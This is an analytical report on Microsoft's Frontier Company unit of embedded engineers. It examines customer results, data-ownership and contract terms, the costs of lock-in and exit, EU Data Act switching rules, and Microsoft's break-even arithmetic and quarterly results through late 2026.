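Microsoft publishes many more figures for customers that use its products, but it rarely credits the results to embedded engineers. Novo Nordisk's project is the only one in Althoff's review of the year that Microsoft links to these engineers. The figures in the table come from that review, except the one for Wells Fargo, which is from Microsoft's *The frontier firm in financial services* (2025). They help show what customers can measure but not what the engineers contribute.

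| Customer | Use of Microsoft's products | Reported figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandiose Supermarkets | Assistant that suggests meals and finds the ingredients | 31% higher conversion (the share of shoppers who buy); baskets worth 20% more | Probably measured; comparison unknown |
| Chow Tai Fook, a jeweller | More than 400 agents for staff | Conversion up by as much as 57% | Probably measured; best case only |
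| Banco Popular Dominicano | Agents that monitor operational risks | Coverage up from about 40% of risks to 100% | Probably measured |
| Wells Fargo | Search agent for 35,000 bankers | Answers in 30 seconds, down from 10 minutes | New time probably measured; old time may be an estimate |
| ASM, a chip-equipment maker | Assistant for security staff | 337 hours saved a week | Probably estimated |
| Stellantis, a carmaker | Moving systems to Azure | 60% smaller data-centre footprint by 2029 | Hoped for |

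Grandiose's figures, a 31% rise in conversion and a 20% rise in the average basket, probably cover only shoppers who used the assistant. Across all shoppers, those increases would raise sales per visit by 57% (1.31 × 1.20 = 1.57), which would be extraordinary for a supermarket. People who used the assistant may have been more likely to buy anyway, since someone looking for a recipe often needs ingredients. To measure the assistant's effect, Grandiose could have shown it to a random half of its shoppers and compared the two halves, but Microsoft does not say whether it did.

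Wells Fargo's saving also shrinks once it includes the searches that bankers still do without the agent. They use it for 75% of searches. If the other 25% still take ten minutes, the average search takes:

(0.75 × 0.5 minutes) + (0.25 × 10 minutes) = about 2.9 minutes

The average then falls by 71%, compared with 95% for searches through the agent. That is still a large improvement, provided the ten-minute figure is accurate and the harder questions aren't all handled outside the agent.

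ASM's figures are more useful than most because the company explains what it did with the time it saved. It moved 20% of its security operations staff to governance, risk and compliance work, and so may have avoided hiring for that work.

Banco Popular's own business teams built agents with Microsoft's low-code tools, which need little programming. This suggests that some customers can get results without the Frontier Company's embedded engineers. The bank's task may have been easier than Novo Nordisk's, though, and Microsoft does not compare the two approaches.

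Microsoft's *Becoming Frontier* describes OneTalent, an AI platform that the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC uses to combine more than 16 older human resources processes. Microsoft has not said that embedded engineers built it.

Althoff's review describes only one figure as a return on investment, and it concerns SimCorp, which sells investment-management software that runs on Azure. An unnamed study found that SimCorp's customers earned a 134% return over three years, or $2.34 back for every dollar spent. That figure covers SimCorp's whole product, so it is weak evidence of the return on Microsoft's AI.

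New Frontier Company cases have been slow to appear. At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft (2026) presented products such as Copilot Workspaces, where people and agents work together. No new customer seems to have become public between August and early December, though the customer page is undated and Microsoft may have added some names after the launch. Five months is a short time to finish a large project, measure it and get the customer's permission to publish the result.

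### Why these cases cannot show the average effect

The eight customers are about 5% of the 164 in Microsoft's trial, if all eight took part. Microsoft chose which customers to publicise, so their good results could come from a programme that earned its customers nothing on average. For example, if returns on the 330 trial projects followed a bell curve with an average ROI of zero and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, half the projects would lose money, but the best eight would still have an average ROI of about 115%.

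The eight published cases are very likely to be better than average, because Microsoft would hardly publicise a project that it knew had failed. But it may not have picked them by ROI. Well-known names and willing executives are also useful in marketing, and a customer with a very profitable system may prefer to keep it secret.

None of the eight has published a comparison with similar work done without the new system. At Novo Nordisk, putting all the trial data into one format would probably have made analysis faster even without an agent. To separate the two effects, the company would need to give some teams only the organised data and others both the data and the agent. Novo Nordisk also uses Anthropic's Claude to write clinical documents, and Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* claims that the time needed for patient documents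 fell "from months to minutes". If Novo Nordisk's research costs fell, both Microsoft and Anthropic could claim credit.

The missing costs are just as important. Suppose McKesson's agent cost $1 million to build, and that it saves a nurse an hour and a half on each appeal. If an hour of a nurse's time costs $60:

- Value of time saved per appeal: 1.5 × $60 = $90.
- Appeals needed to recover the cost: $1 million ÷ $90 = about 11,100.

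That would take more than nine years at 100 appeals a month, but less than six months at 2,000 a month. McKesson might also earn money by selling the drugs that insurers agree to cover after an appeal. Without knowing the number of appeals and the price of the agent, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the project was worth the money.

### Reasons to take the cases seriously

The executives who vouch for these projects have given their names and job titles. Cherecwich and Prabhu can see figures that outsiders cannot, and their colleagues would notice if they praised a system that nobody used. They also have reasons to speak favorably, because they may have approved the project and depend on Microsoft for other work. Their statements are good evidence that the systems exist and that some senior people like them, but much weaker evidence about profit.

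Prabhu's account is the most convincing because it explains how the gain could arise. Researchers used to wait for a few specialists, and the agent now does the first analysis. Novo Nordisk also describes things a sales presentation might leave out, including its staff's early scepticism and the testing needed to satisfy a regulated industry.

Novo Nordisk is extending its agent to clinical trial design and decisions about which drugs to develop. It had previously worked with Microsoft on models that predict patients' risk of cardiovascular disease, and a senior vice president said one of them did better than the best clinical standards. If Novo Nordisk is paying for the extension, that is better evidence of the agent's value than praise, but neither company has disclosed who is paying or whether Microsoft's engineers are still involved.

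Other customers have bought more of Microsoft's standard products after trying them. Barclays started with 15,000 Copilot users and expanded to 100,000. Siemens decided to adopt the full GitHub platform after a successful Copilot rollout to 30,000 people, according to Cloud Wars. In July Microsoft told investors that Stellantis and Wells Fargo had each bought at least 60,000 Copilot seats. At the list price, 60,000 seats would cost $21.6 million a year.

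These purchases show that large companies were willing to buy more licences after their first order, but they may have done so because they got a discount or feared falling behind competitors. Microsoft has not published a case in which a customer measured what its first team of engineers achieved and then paid full price for a second.

### Delays, cancellations and criticism

No Frontier Company project is publicly known to have failed, run late or lost its customer's support. Critics have focused on the general approach. Ellison, for instance, calls it an expensive, labour-intensive experiment but does not name a project that went wrong.

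Some projects have almost certainly disappointed customers. Even if each of the 330 trial projects had a 95% chance of success, about 16 would fail on average. Customers have little reason to announce that they wasted money, and their contracts with Microsoft may prevent them from discussing the work. If a listed company wrote off a large system, the loss might appear in its accounts, but most of these projects are probably too small for investors to notice.

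## Who keeps the knowledge, and how hard it is to leave Microsoft

A customer that lets Microsoft's engineers build its AI systems can become dependent on Microsoft in two ways. Microsoft may learn things about the business that would be useful to the customer's rivals, and the customer may end up with a system that works only with Microsoft's products. Since June 2026, Microsoft's executives have talked a lot about the first risk, mostly as a danger from other companies' AI models, and much less about the second.

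### Nadella's essays of June and July 2026

On 14 June, less than three weeks before the launch, Satya Nadella published an essay about who will profit from AI. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, he feared "a small number of AI systems capturing all the economic returns". He wrote that "the political economy will simply not tolerate it." Suppose an insurer's claims staff spend a year correcting an AI model's mistakes. If the model's maker learns from those corrections, it can sell the same skill to every other insurer, and the first insurer loses an advantage it took decades to build. If this happened across the economy, a few model makers would collect the profits of whole industries.

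His remedy was for each company to keep the learning for itself. Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* describes his plan as a loop between "human capital", which is what employees know, and "token capital", roughly the AI capability a company builds up. Nadella's test of whether a company controls its own future, according to GeekWire, is whether it can switch AI models without losing the knowledge it has accumulated.

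Nadella developed the argument on 12 July in an essay on what he called the Reverse Information Paradox. The name recalls the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. In Nadella's version, the buyer gives information away. poppastring's *Reverse Information Paradox by Satya Nadella* reproduces his comparison with older software. A company that bought a copy of Word paid once, and Microsoft learned nothing about the contracts the company wrote with it. A company that uses an AI model pays for it and also gives up knowledge, because the model works better the more information it receives.

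Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, says models learn from employees' prompts, agents' use of software tools and, above all, the corrections staff make to a model's mistakes. PPC Land points out that this differs from an ordinary privacy complaint, because even if a company never uploads a secret document, its employees' corrections gradually add up to a record of their professional judgment.

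Nadella wants companies to own their prompts, feedback, evaluations, organisational memory and adapted models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*. He wrote that "what you create should belong to you." At the Ignite conference on 17 November, he made "ownership over your organization's intelligence and learning" one of three priorities for AI, alongside human ambition and trust, Microsoft reports.

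The mechanism he describes is plausible, but it works only if the model's maker is allowed to train on what customers type. OpenAI and Anthropic have long said that by default they do not train on data from business accounts. Personal accounts are a bigger risk, and MIT NANDA found that employees often use them for work. Nolan reports no case of an AI lab using a customer's know-how to compete with that customer.

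Nadella also has a commercial interest in the argument. Nolan notes that Microsoft sells the kind of private cloud environment Nadella recommends, and has put billions into OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies he is warning about. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* accuses Microsoft of helping to build the trap. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, made a similar argument that month, and his firm also sells a way to use any model without exposing company secrets.

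In March 2025 Nadella had said that models were "getting commoditized", meaning cheap and interchangeable. If that is right, no model maker can charge enough to absorb an industry's profits. His later fear makes sense only if a few models stay well ahead or learn things from customers that other models can't.

### What the data promise permits

In the launch announcement, Judson Althoff called protecting customers' knowledge "non-negotiable". He promised that Microsoft would not use their data, intellectual property or competitive advantage to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them in their industry".

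Taken literally, those last words allow Microsoft to train on customer data as long as this does not commoditise what makes the customer different. Some of that training is harmless, such as adapting a model that only the customer will use. But Microsoft could also train a shared model on an insurer's routine letters if it decided that every insurer writes much the same ones. Althoff did not say who would decide what makes a customer different.

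The binding rules are in Microsoft's contracts, mainly Microsoft's *For Online Services* and its separate terms for consulting.

| Document | Microsoft's commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement | No training that commoditises what sets a customer apart | Other training on customer data |
| Terms for online services | No training of generative foundation models on customer data without the customer's documented instructions | Other kinds of model; what engineers learn on a project |
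| Consulting terms, before August 2026 | No disclosure of the customer's identity or confidential information when Microsoft reuses technical information | Use of that technical information to improve Microsoft's products |

The contract gives customers more protection on training than the announcement does. Microsoft would need the insurer's documented instructions before it could train a generative foundation model on those routine letters, whether or not they were distinctive. Microsoft also agrees that it does not own what its AI services produce for the customer.

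The protection covers generative foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as Copilot, but does not mention smaller models that rank search results or detect fraud. Microsoft's separate data protection addendum has further rules on how the company may process customer data. Some models in Microsoft's catalogue come from other companies under their own terms, so a customer that picks one has to check what its maker may do with the data.

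Web IQ, which gives agents web search results, is another exception. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), the data protection addendum does not apply to it, and the data customers send leaves their chosen geographic boundary. If an agent looked up a supplier and included a disputed contract term in its search, that term would go outside the usual protections.

Microsoft also bars customers from using its generative AI services to create training data for a model that does substantially the same job as a Microsoft AI service, though it makes exceptions for certain models in Foundry. According to Nolan, Nadella complained in July that AI labs train on the open internet while restricting their own customers in this way.

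### Who owns what the engineers build

On 1 August, a month after the launch, Microsoft added ownership rules to its consulting terms, as Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records. They apply when a customer has no separate services agreement that overrides them. SAMexpert explains that ownership depends on where each piece of work started:

- If Microsoft's engineers improve something the customer already had, such as its own code, the customer owns the improvement. Microsoft may reuse the generic parts as long as it reveals nothing confidential.
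- If they improve something of Microsoft's, Microsoft owns the result.
- If they create something new, such as an agent built from scratch, Microsoft owns it, even if the customer paid for the work. The customer may use and change it, but only for its own internal business.

The last rule is hard to reconcile with Nadella's view that what a company creates should belong to it. It would also prevent some customers from selling what they paid to have built. LogicGate, an Ode client, plans to sell its agent, but Microsoft's default terms would forbid this if the agent were new work. LSEG and Siemens already sell products that Microsoft's engineers helped build, so they either own the results as improvements to their own software or negotiated different terms.

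Microsoft has not published its contracts for Frontier Company projects, and they may be more generous than its default terms. In 2025 it promised customers of its Agent Factory programme that they would keep control of their intellectual property and any improvements. But a customer that signs a work order describing only the tasks, dates and price could end up with the default terms. It would also get the software "as is", because Microsoft has given no warranty since August on the code its consultants deliver, including code the customer has paid for.

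Some knowledge leaves with the engineers. Either side may later use general ideas and methods that its people remember without notes, but those people may not deliberately memorise confidential information or disclose it. An engineer who has spent six months on one bank's credit checks will do better work at the next bank. This is normal in consulting, and customers also benefit from the experience engineers bring from elsewhere.

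A clause in an earlier version of Microsoft's *Professional Services* went further by giving each side a permanent, free licence to use in its products any "expertise and knowledge, including industry knowhow" that the other volunteered. Microsoft's summary of the August changes does not mention removing this clause. A customer whose specialists will spend months explaining their work to Microsoft's engineers should check whether it still applies.

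### What a customer would have to move

GeekWire raised the main objection on launch day, saying that customers may be free to change models, but a system built by Microsoft's engineers will naturally run on Microsoft's cloud and related products, "making it very difficult to jump ship". Lane Shelton of Directions on Microsoft, which advises Microsoft's customers, told Foley that an embedded engineer brings more than engineering help: "That’s Microsoft’s roadmap being installed as your architecture."

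How right they are depends on which part of the system the customer wants to move. This table covers each layer of a typical agent built on Microsoft's products. The assessments are judgments, since no Frontier Company customer is known to have left.

| Layer | What the customer can take | What it has to redo | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Often the same model from another cloud | Adjust the instructions and repeat the tests | Low to moderate |
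| Instructions and test questions | Text files, if it owns them and has copies | Very little | Low |
| Agent built in ordinary code | The code | Connections to Azure services | Moderate |
| Agent built in Copilot Studio | The design | Most of the agent | High |
| Data in Fabric | Tables and documents | Data feeds, reports and access rules | Moderate to high |
| Business context in Microsoft's IQ products | Written definitions and source files | Search indexes, links between records and the agent's memory | High |
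| Identity and controls in Entra and Agent 365 | Lists of agents and activity logs | Permissions, monitoring and security approval | High |

The model is one of the easiest parts to change, although most companies in VentureBeat's survey that had switched models needed at least a few weeks of engineering. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are also available through Amazon's Bedrock, so a customer could leave Azure without giving them up.

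Copying the data is usually quick. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, 100 terabytes would take about 22 hours. LSEG's 33 petabytes would take about ten months at that speed, but few companies have nearly that much. Fabric stores tables in an open format that other suppliers' tools can read. The slow part is rebuilding the programs that update those tables every night and the rules about who can see which data.

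Business context is harder to move because much of it exists only as connections between Microsoft products. For example, a company that moved its agent to Amazon and gave up Work IQ would need another way to tell the agent who is working on a project.

The controls in the table's last row may take the longest to replace. Entra, Microsoft's sign-in system, comes with most of the company's online services and determines what each employee can open. An agent that approves refunds needs an identity, a spending limit and a record of its decisions. A bank that moves the agent off Microsoft has to set all of this up again and persuade its security staff, and perhaps its regulator, that the new version is safe.

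Lock-in also affects customers who never leave, because it lets a supplier charge them more. Microsoft's terms allow it to change consumption prices. If a rival offers the same service at a fair price, the most extra that Microsoft could charge before leaving becomes worthwhile is roughly:

extra charge per year = cost of moving ÷ years the customer expects to use the system

Suppose a system costs $1 million a year to run, moving it would cost $600,000, and the customer expects to use it for three more years. Microsoft could charge up to $200,000 (20%) more per year than the rival. If the customer had kept its code and data easy to move, so that leaving cost only $150,000, the limit would be $50,000 (5%) more per year.

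Many large companies already depend on Microsoft for email, documents and sign-in, so a single agent may not make leaving much harder. A company that moves its data from Amazon or Google to Azure for the project adds more to its dependence on Microsoft. The other deployment businesses create similar dependence, and DeployCo's customers also have less choice of model.

### Microsoft's reply

Althoff wrote in the launch announcement that depending on one technology supplier is as undesirable for customers as depending on one model. He described how Microsoft lets customers choose among models but did not explain how they could leave Microsoft.

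In July, Nadella said Microsoft keeps an AI system's memory, context and "harness" separate from any one family of models, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. If the customer changes models, everything else stays in place. Nadella also said Microsoft offered more than 11,000 models and that the number of customers using models from several providers had grown fivefold since January.

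He also argued that depending on one model is dangerous, because its maker may withdraw it or the model may refuse a task. Nolan writes that the US government's block on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models had made companies consider using more than one supplier.

This answers the concern about models well but does not answer the objection about the cloud, because the memory, context and harness can all run on Microsoft's products. A customer could pass Nadella's test by changing models every month and still be unable to leave Azure at a reasonable cost. State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026) interprets another of Nadella's July posts as a plan to make other companies' models swappable parts "in a system it controls". Unhyped AI similarly argues that Nadella is protecting Microsoft's position as the place where a company's learning is stored and managed.

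The Work IQ API is better evidence of Microsoft's openness than its list of models. An API is a standard way for one program to request data from another, and since 16 June agents built by customers or other companies have been able to use Work IQ through one. They don't need a Copilot licence, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Work IQ API*. An agent on a rival's cloud could therefore keep using the context in a company's Microsoft emails and files, although Microsoft charges for each use in Copilot Credits. That makes a partial move easier, but the customer still depends on Microsoft for the context.

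Staying with one supplier also has benefits. Zac Paulson of ABM Technology Group, a Microsoft partner, told CRN that it is "emotionally taxing" to deal with 27 different places for IT products. A company that built every system to be movable to any cloud would spend money on an option it might never use and have to avoid some of Azure's most convenient features. Some lock-in is worth accepting if the customer knows roughly what it will cost.

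### What to agree before the project starts

Customers have the most bargaining power before they sign. Shelton advises them to understand what Microsoft's engineers are installing before their next contract renewal, not after it. These are the most useful things to settle:

- **Ownership:** the customer should own new agents, prompts, test questions and records of corrections, or at least have the right to let subsidiaries and other suppliers use them. If it may want to sell the system, the contract has to allow that.
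- **Training:** Redress Compliance (2026), a consultancy that negotiates with Microsoft for customers, recommends getting the ban on training confirmed in writing for the particular services involved. The customer could extend the ban to smaller models and to what the engineers learn.
- **Code and data:** the engineers should write important agents in ordinary code, save it in the customer's own repository and keep data in open formats.
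- **Tests:** the customer should keep its own copy of the test questions and run them on another supplier's model at least once a year.
- **Exit:** the contract should state how long Microsoft will help with a move, at what price, and in what format it will hand over logs and definitions.

Test questions are particularly valuable because they let a customer check whether a replacement works as well as the original. Without them, a company might stay with Microsoft because it can't tell whether anything else is good enough. Rebuilding one small agent on another cloud is an even better check. If that takes two engineers a week, the customer has a realistic idea of how much work leaving would take, and Microsoft's sales staff will know that the customer can leave.

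Microsoft tells Copilot customers that they can move their data at any time, and its online terms allow 90 days to extract data from a disabled account. But in June it added a ban on scraping and "other data extraction methods" to its general rules. The ban is presumably aimed at abuse, but a customer planning to copy years of agent logs should get the method approved in writing. It should also turn off services it no longer needs, because it must still pay for consumption after a user's licence ends.

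### The EU Data Act

Customers in the European Union have some exit rights by law. The EU Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers cloud providers that serve EU customers, wherever the provider is based. Novo Nordisk, Siemens and BMW can therefore use it, while British and American companies generally can't, except through their EU businesses. As of December 2026, the main rules on changing provider are:

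- A provider may require no more than two months' notice.
- It must normally complete the switch within 30 days after that. If this is technically impossible, it must explain why and may take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once.
- The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
- The provider may charge for switching, but no more than the switch costs it. From 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing, including for transferring the data out.

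The act requires the old provider to help the customer switch, but not to make the new system work. For basic computing and storage, the provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results elsewhere. For more advanced services, which include most of the products in a Frontier Company project, it must offer open interfaces and let the customer export its data in a machine-readable format. The customer still pays its own engineers to rebuild agents and permissions, and the provider can keep its trade secrets. The act also does not ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

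Custom-built services face looser rules. If a provider has built most of a service's main features for one customer and does not sell the service widely, it can still charge for switching after January 2027 and does not have to follow the common technical standards. The provider must tell the customer this before they sign. An agent that Microsoft builds and runs for a single company could qualify. If the company runs the agent itself on Azure, the ordinary rules apply to Azure, but the company's right to take the agent's code elsewhere depends on its contract with Microsoft.

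## How Microsoft expects to earn the money back, and its results to December 2026

Microsoft has given investors no forecast of what the Frontier Company will earn. Lane Shelton of Directions on Microsoft gave the clearest account of how the unit could pay for itself, telling Foley that "free deployment is the customer acquisition cost and the consumption meters are the payback." In this account, Microsoft accepts a loss on the engineers to win a customer, who then pays for computing and AI for years.

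Shelton says Microsoft did the same when it moved customers to Azure. For example, a company that ran payroll on its own machines might get help moving it to Microsoft's data centres, then pay for Azure every month. AI is a riskier investment for Microsoft because a new agent brings in consumption fees only if people use it, whereas payroll has to run every month, so the bill is easy to predict.

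Microsoft has partly confirmed this reading. On the earnings call of 28 October, an analyst asked whether office workers' employers would take up consumption billing as quickly as software developers had (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected them to be slower. She said this was "why we've made the investment into the frontier company", along with changes in how Microsoft sells. She wanted customers to make full use of their Copilot licences and to understand when paying by consumption was worth it. So the engineers are there partly to increase use, but Hood did not say that their work is free.

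Northern Trust is an example of how Microsoft could earn the money back. The bank has used Microsoft's embedded engineers, and in July Microsoft named it as a user of its customer-service software. Across all customers, use of paid credits in that software had quadrupled in a quarter. By October the bank was testing Perception, a security product for which Microsoft expects to charge by usage. There is no evidence that the engineers led the bank to either product.

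### What customers pay for the engineers

Neither Althoff's launch post nor Microsoft's page for the unit gives a price. "Free deployment" is Shelton's description, not Microsoft's stated policy. In 2025 Gumpert reported that Microsoft was about to follow other AI vendors in offering free engineers, but Microsoft's standard consulting terms also cover paid work. The price may well vary by customer.

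Microsoft's accounts suggest that by September 2026 it had not started charging the full cost of engineering work it used to give away. Engineers' fees probably go into a line called "Frontier and support services", which took in about $2 billion between July and September. Revenue in that line grew 4%, or about $80 million, and Hood attributed the growth to support. If 6,000 people cost $250,000 a year each, they cost $375 million a quarter. The line would have grown far more if Microsoft had started charging that much. Hood expected growth in the low to mid single digits for the next quarter too.

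The two likely remaining explanations are that Microsoft charges little for the engineers, or that it charges about as much as it did when many of them worked in its older consulting groups.

No Frontier Company contract with a fee that depends on results is publicly known. Althoff has promised measurable outcomes, but a project can have a target without the price depending on it. Suppose a project takes five people three months and costs Microsoft about $312,500:

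| Arrangement | Fee if the agent saves $1 million | Fee if it saves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Free engineers | $0 | $0 |
| Fixed fee at cost | $312,500 | $312,500 |
| 40% of the savings | $400,000 | $0 |

In all three cases, the customer also pays consumption charges. Even if the engineers are free, a customer whose agent saves nothing still loses its staff's time and whatever it spent on computing. Microsoft's fee depends on the customer's gain only in the last case. Such contracts are hard to write, and fewer than 10% of clients at Ode, Anthropic's venture, had one.

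### The break-even sum

Microsoft's cloud products had a gross margin of 65% between April and June 2026, or 65 cents per dollar of sales. To recover $2.5 billion at that margin, Microsoft needs:

added sales = $2.5 billion ÷ 0.65 = about $3.8 billion

That is 1.8% of the $214 billion that Microsoft's cloud products brought in during the year to June 2026. If that amount came entirely from Azure, it would be nearly 4% of the $101.9 billion in annual Azure sales reported in The Star's *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift* (2026).

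The sum assumes that the new sales are as profitable as the average cloud product. They may be less profitable, since Hood has blamed falling cloud margins partly on Azure's growing share of sales and on investment in AI infrastructure. It also assumes that none of the sales would have happened without the engineers. A bank that gets engineers may already have planned to spend more on Azure, especially if Microsoft chose it because it was keen on AI. The target rises quickly if either assumption is wrong:

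| Gross margin | Share of added sales that would have come anyway | Added sales needed | Share of 2026 cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | None | $3.8 billion | 1.8% |
| 65% | Half | $7.7 billion | 3.6% |
| 40% | None | $6.3 billion | 2.9% |
| 40% | Half | $12.5 billion | 5.8% |

Customer fees and counting only new spending would both lower all these figures, because Microsoft may have already planned to spend some of the $2.5 billion. Microsoft can also make the sales over several years.

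The most favourable figure, an extra $1.6 million in spending per customer, looks achievable. It assumes the unit serves 2,400 customers, the most it could plausibly reach in a year. The $1.6 million would pay for about 4,400 Copilot seats for a year at the list price, or 320,000 agent tasks at 500 credits each. A company with 10,000 office workers would reach 320,000 tasks if each worker gave an agent 32. If the unit served only 1,200 customers, each would have to spend an extra $3.2 million.

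The same method gives the payback time for one project:

years to pay back = project cost ÷ (added sales per year × gross margin × share that is really new)

Suppose the $312,500 project leads the customer to spend $500,000 more each year:

- At a 65% margin, with all the sales new: $312,500 ÷ $325,000 = about one year.
- At a 40% margin, with half the sales new: $312,500 ÷ $100,000 = about three years.

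Customers may spend less as they learn to run agents more cheaply. Satya Nadella said in October that many start with a leading model and later switch some of the work to cheaper ones. Unilever, for example, had put a Microsoft model trained on its own records into a system that takes orders and handles disputes with retailers. If the bill in the slower example halved after the first year, the payback would take more than five years instead of three. But cheaper models could raise Microsoft's margin on each dollar of sales, as Hood suggested in July, and that would make up for some of the lost sales.

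### Results from April to September 2026

Since the launch, Microsoft has reported quarterly results twice, on 29 July and 28 October. The first report covers the three months before the Frontier Company started, and the second covers its first three months.

| Measure | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Azure revenue | $29.4 billion, up 42% | $33.2 billion, up 48% |
| All cloud revenue | $59.3 billion, up 27% | $63.9 billion, up 30% |
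| Cloud gross margin | 65% | 66% |
| Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats | More than 30 million | Not disclosed |
| Commercial bookings | Up 10% | Down 12% |
| Contracted revenue still to come | $678 billion | $677 billion |
| Capital spending | $41 billion | $45.2 billion |

Azure's dollar figure for the later quarter comes from *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Microsoft reported Azure growth of 43% in July, but in September it changed the definition of Azure to exclude GitHub's cloud services, the Security Copilot assistant and some health-care products (The Next Web, 2026). Growth for April to June was 42% on the new definition, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*, so that is the figure to compare with October's 48%.

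Copilot grew from 20 million paid seats to 30 million from one quarter to the next, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Thirty million is about 7% of Microsoft's 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 users. At the list price, those seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year, though large customers usually pay less.

Hood confirmed in October that Microsoft was not updating the number. Nadella instead reported that daily users of Copilot had risen nearly 50% in three months and that Volkswagen planned to give it to more than 330,000 employees. The rise in daily users could mean that Microsoft had sold more seats or that people who already had one were using it more often.

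The number of Copilot customers using paid credits, a form of consumption billing, grew by more than 75% in the quarter, but Microsoft did not give the starting number or say how much they spent. Nadella said consumption billing is appealing because a business department can pay for an agent that does valuable work for it, while the IT department usually buys the seats. Microsoft can therefore draw on both departments' budgets.

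The count of paying customers will soon be a worse guide to demand. On 1 December, Microsoft turned on usage-based billing by default for Copilot Business, its licence for organisations with up to 300 seats. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the default limit is 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month. The firms that manage these licences can change the limit or set it to zero. Many small businesses could start paying for credits without meeting a Frontier Company engineer.

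Bookings, the value of contracts signed in a quarter, fell 12%, but this is weak evidence against the Frontier Company. Hood attributed the fall to unusually large Azure commitments a year earlier. Bookings are also a poor measure of consumption, because customers can pay as they go without first signing a large contract. On an earlier call, covered in Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Microsoft’s Q1 Earnings Call*, Hood warned that the move to usage-based pricing might make bookings less predictable in the short term.

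Hood reported "weaker sales execution" in E3, an older Microsoft 365 subscription, and in products sold on their own. Microsoft had cut commercial sales jobs in July, though she did not connect the two. If the cuts did hurt sales, the break-even calculation leaves out the revenue lost by moving money from sales to deployment.

### Where the unit appears in the accounts

Of the two reporting segments that Microsoft introduced in September, Agents and Infra contains nearly everything it sells to organisations, and Devices and Consumer contains Windows, Xbox and advertising. *Microsoft Announces Major Overhaul of its Financial Reporting* lists the business lines in Agents and Infra. If the Frontier Company succeeds, most of the money will appear in lines that don't carry its name:

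| Business line | Growth, July to September | What a successful project could add |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 48% | Computing and model use by agents |
| Microsoft 365 commercial cloud | 17% | Copilot seats and credits |
| Industry solutions | 10% | Paid use of agents in sales and service software |
| Productivity and server licensing | −3% | Little |
| Frontier and support services | 4% | Engineers' fees |

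Microsoft doesn't report the unit's results separately. *FY27 Q1*, Microsoft's October press release, doesn't mention Frontier and support services among the segment's highlights. Hood gave that line's growth on the earnings call, but it covers much more than the unit's engineers. Microsoft has not disclosed the unit's costs or fees, or how much more its customers spend on other Microsoft products.

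An investor could mistake success for failure. If Microsoft sent engineers free of charge to a bank that had been paying it for consultants, services revenue would fall at once, while the extra Azure revenue might take a year to appear. Services revenue could also look healthy even though customers soon stopped using the projects they had paid for.

In October, Nadella said forward-deployed engineers were helping customers use Discovery, Microsoft's platform for scientific research. He said Saint-Gobain, the ninth customer Microsoft has named, had used it to develop low-carbon building materials faster. He did not say how much faster, or whether these engineers belonged to the Frontier Company.

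### Why Azure's growth does not show that the unit works

The unit is too small to stand out in Microsoft's results. Cloud revenue between July and September was about $14.7 billion higher than a year earlier. If the engineers brought in the full $3.8 billion evenly over a year, they would add about $950 million a quarter, or around 6% of that increase. Without that $950 million, cloud revenue would have grown 28% instead of 30%, and Azure would still have grown quickly even if every Frontier Company project had failed.

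Hood also attributed the 48% partly to Microsoft's engineers getting more work out of its existing processors, which freed capacity to sell, and to customers paying more per token (the small unit of text by which suppliers measure AI use) than Microsoft had expected. Nadella also credited better models from OpenAI. One analyst on the call put OpenAI at 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter, which would be about $10 billion. A change in OpenAI's plans could therefore affect Microsoft's results more than a full year of the Frontier Company's work.

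The timing doesn't suggest that the unit drove Copilot's growth either. Copilot gained about 10 million seats between April and June, before the unit launched. The trial was under way by then, but its 164 customers are unlikely to account for most of those seats.

Microsoft could run a better test with its own billing records by comparing how spending changed at companies that got engineers and at similar companies that did not. Some customers will have to wait anyway, so it could choose at random which of the equally suitable ones get engineers first.

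Even a good result would show only that the Frontier Company pays off for Microsoft, not for its customers.

### Investors' doubts

Analysts on the two earnings calls asked mostly about Azure, Copilot and data centres, and none asked about the Frontier Company by name. In July, Estrada raised the main doubt about the unit, asking whether it would turn Microsoft's heavy spending on AI into lasting, high-margin growth or merely delay the payback.

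Selling engineers' time is less profitable than selling software. Accenture's gross margin is 32%, about half that of Microsoft's cloud. But the unit is small enough for Microsoft to absorb a loss. Even if the whole $2.5 billion were new money, spent in one year, and earned nothing, it would equal 1.6% of Microsoft's $155 billion operating profit for fiscal 2026. The low margin would be a more serious concern if every new agent needed as many engineers as the first. Microsoft would then have to hire tens of thousands of people to reach most of its large customers, and its business would start to look like Accenture's. Palantir avoided this by turning its engineers' work into products.

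The payback on data centres matters much more. Roughly three-quarters of capital spending between July and September went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and Microsoft has to recover that cost before the equipment becomes outdated. It will do so faster if the engineers get customers using agents a year sooner, but if projects take too long, it has to pay for both the engineers and the idle processors.

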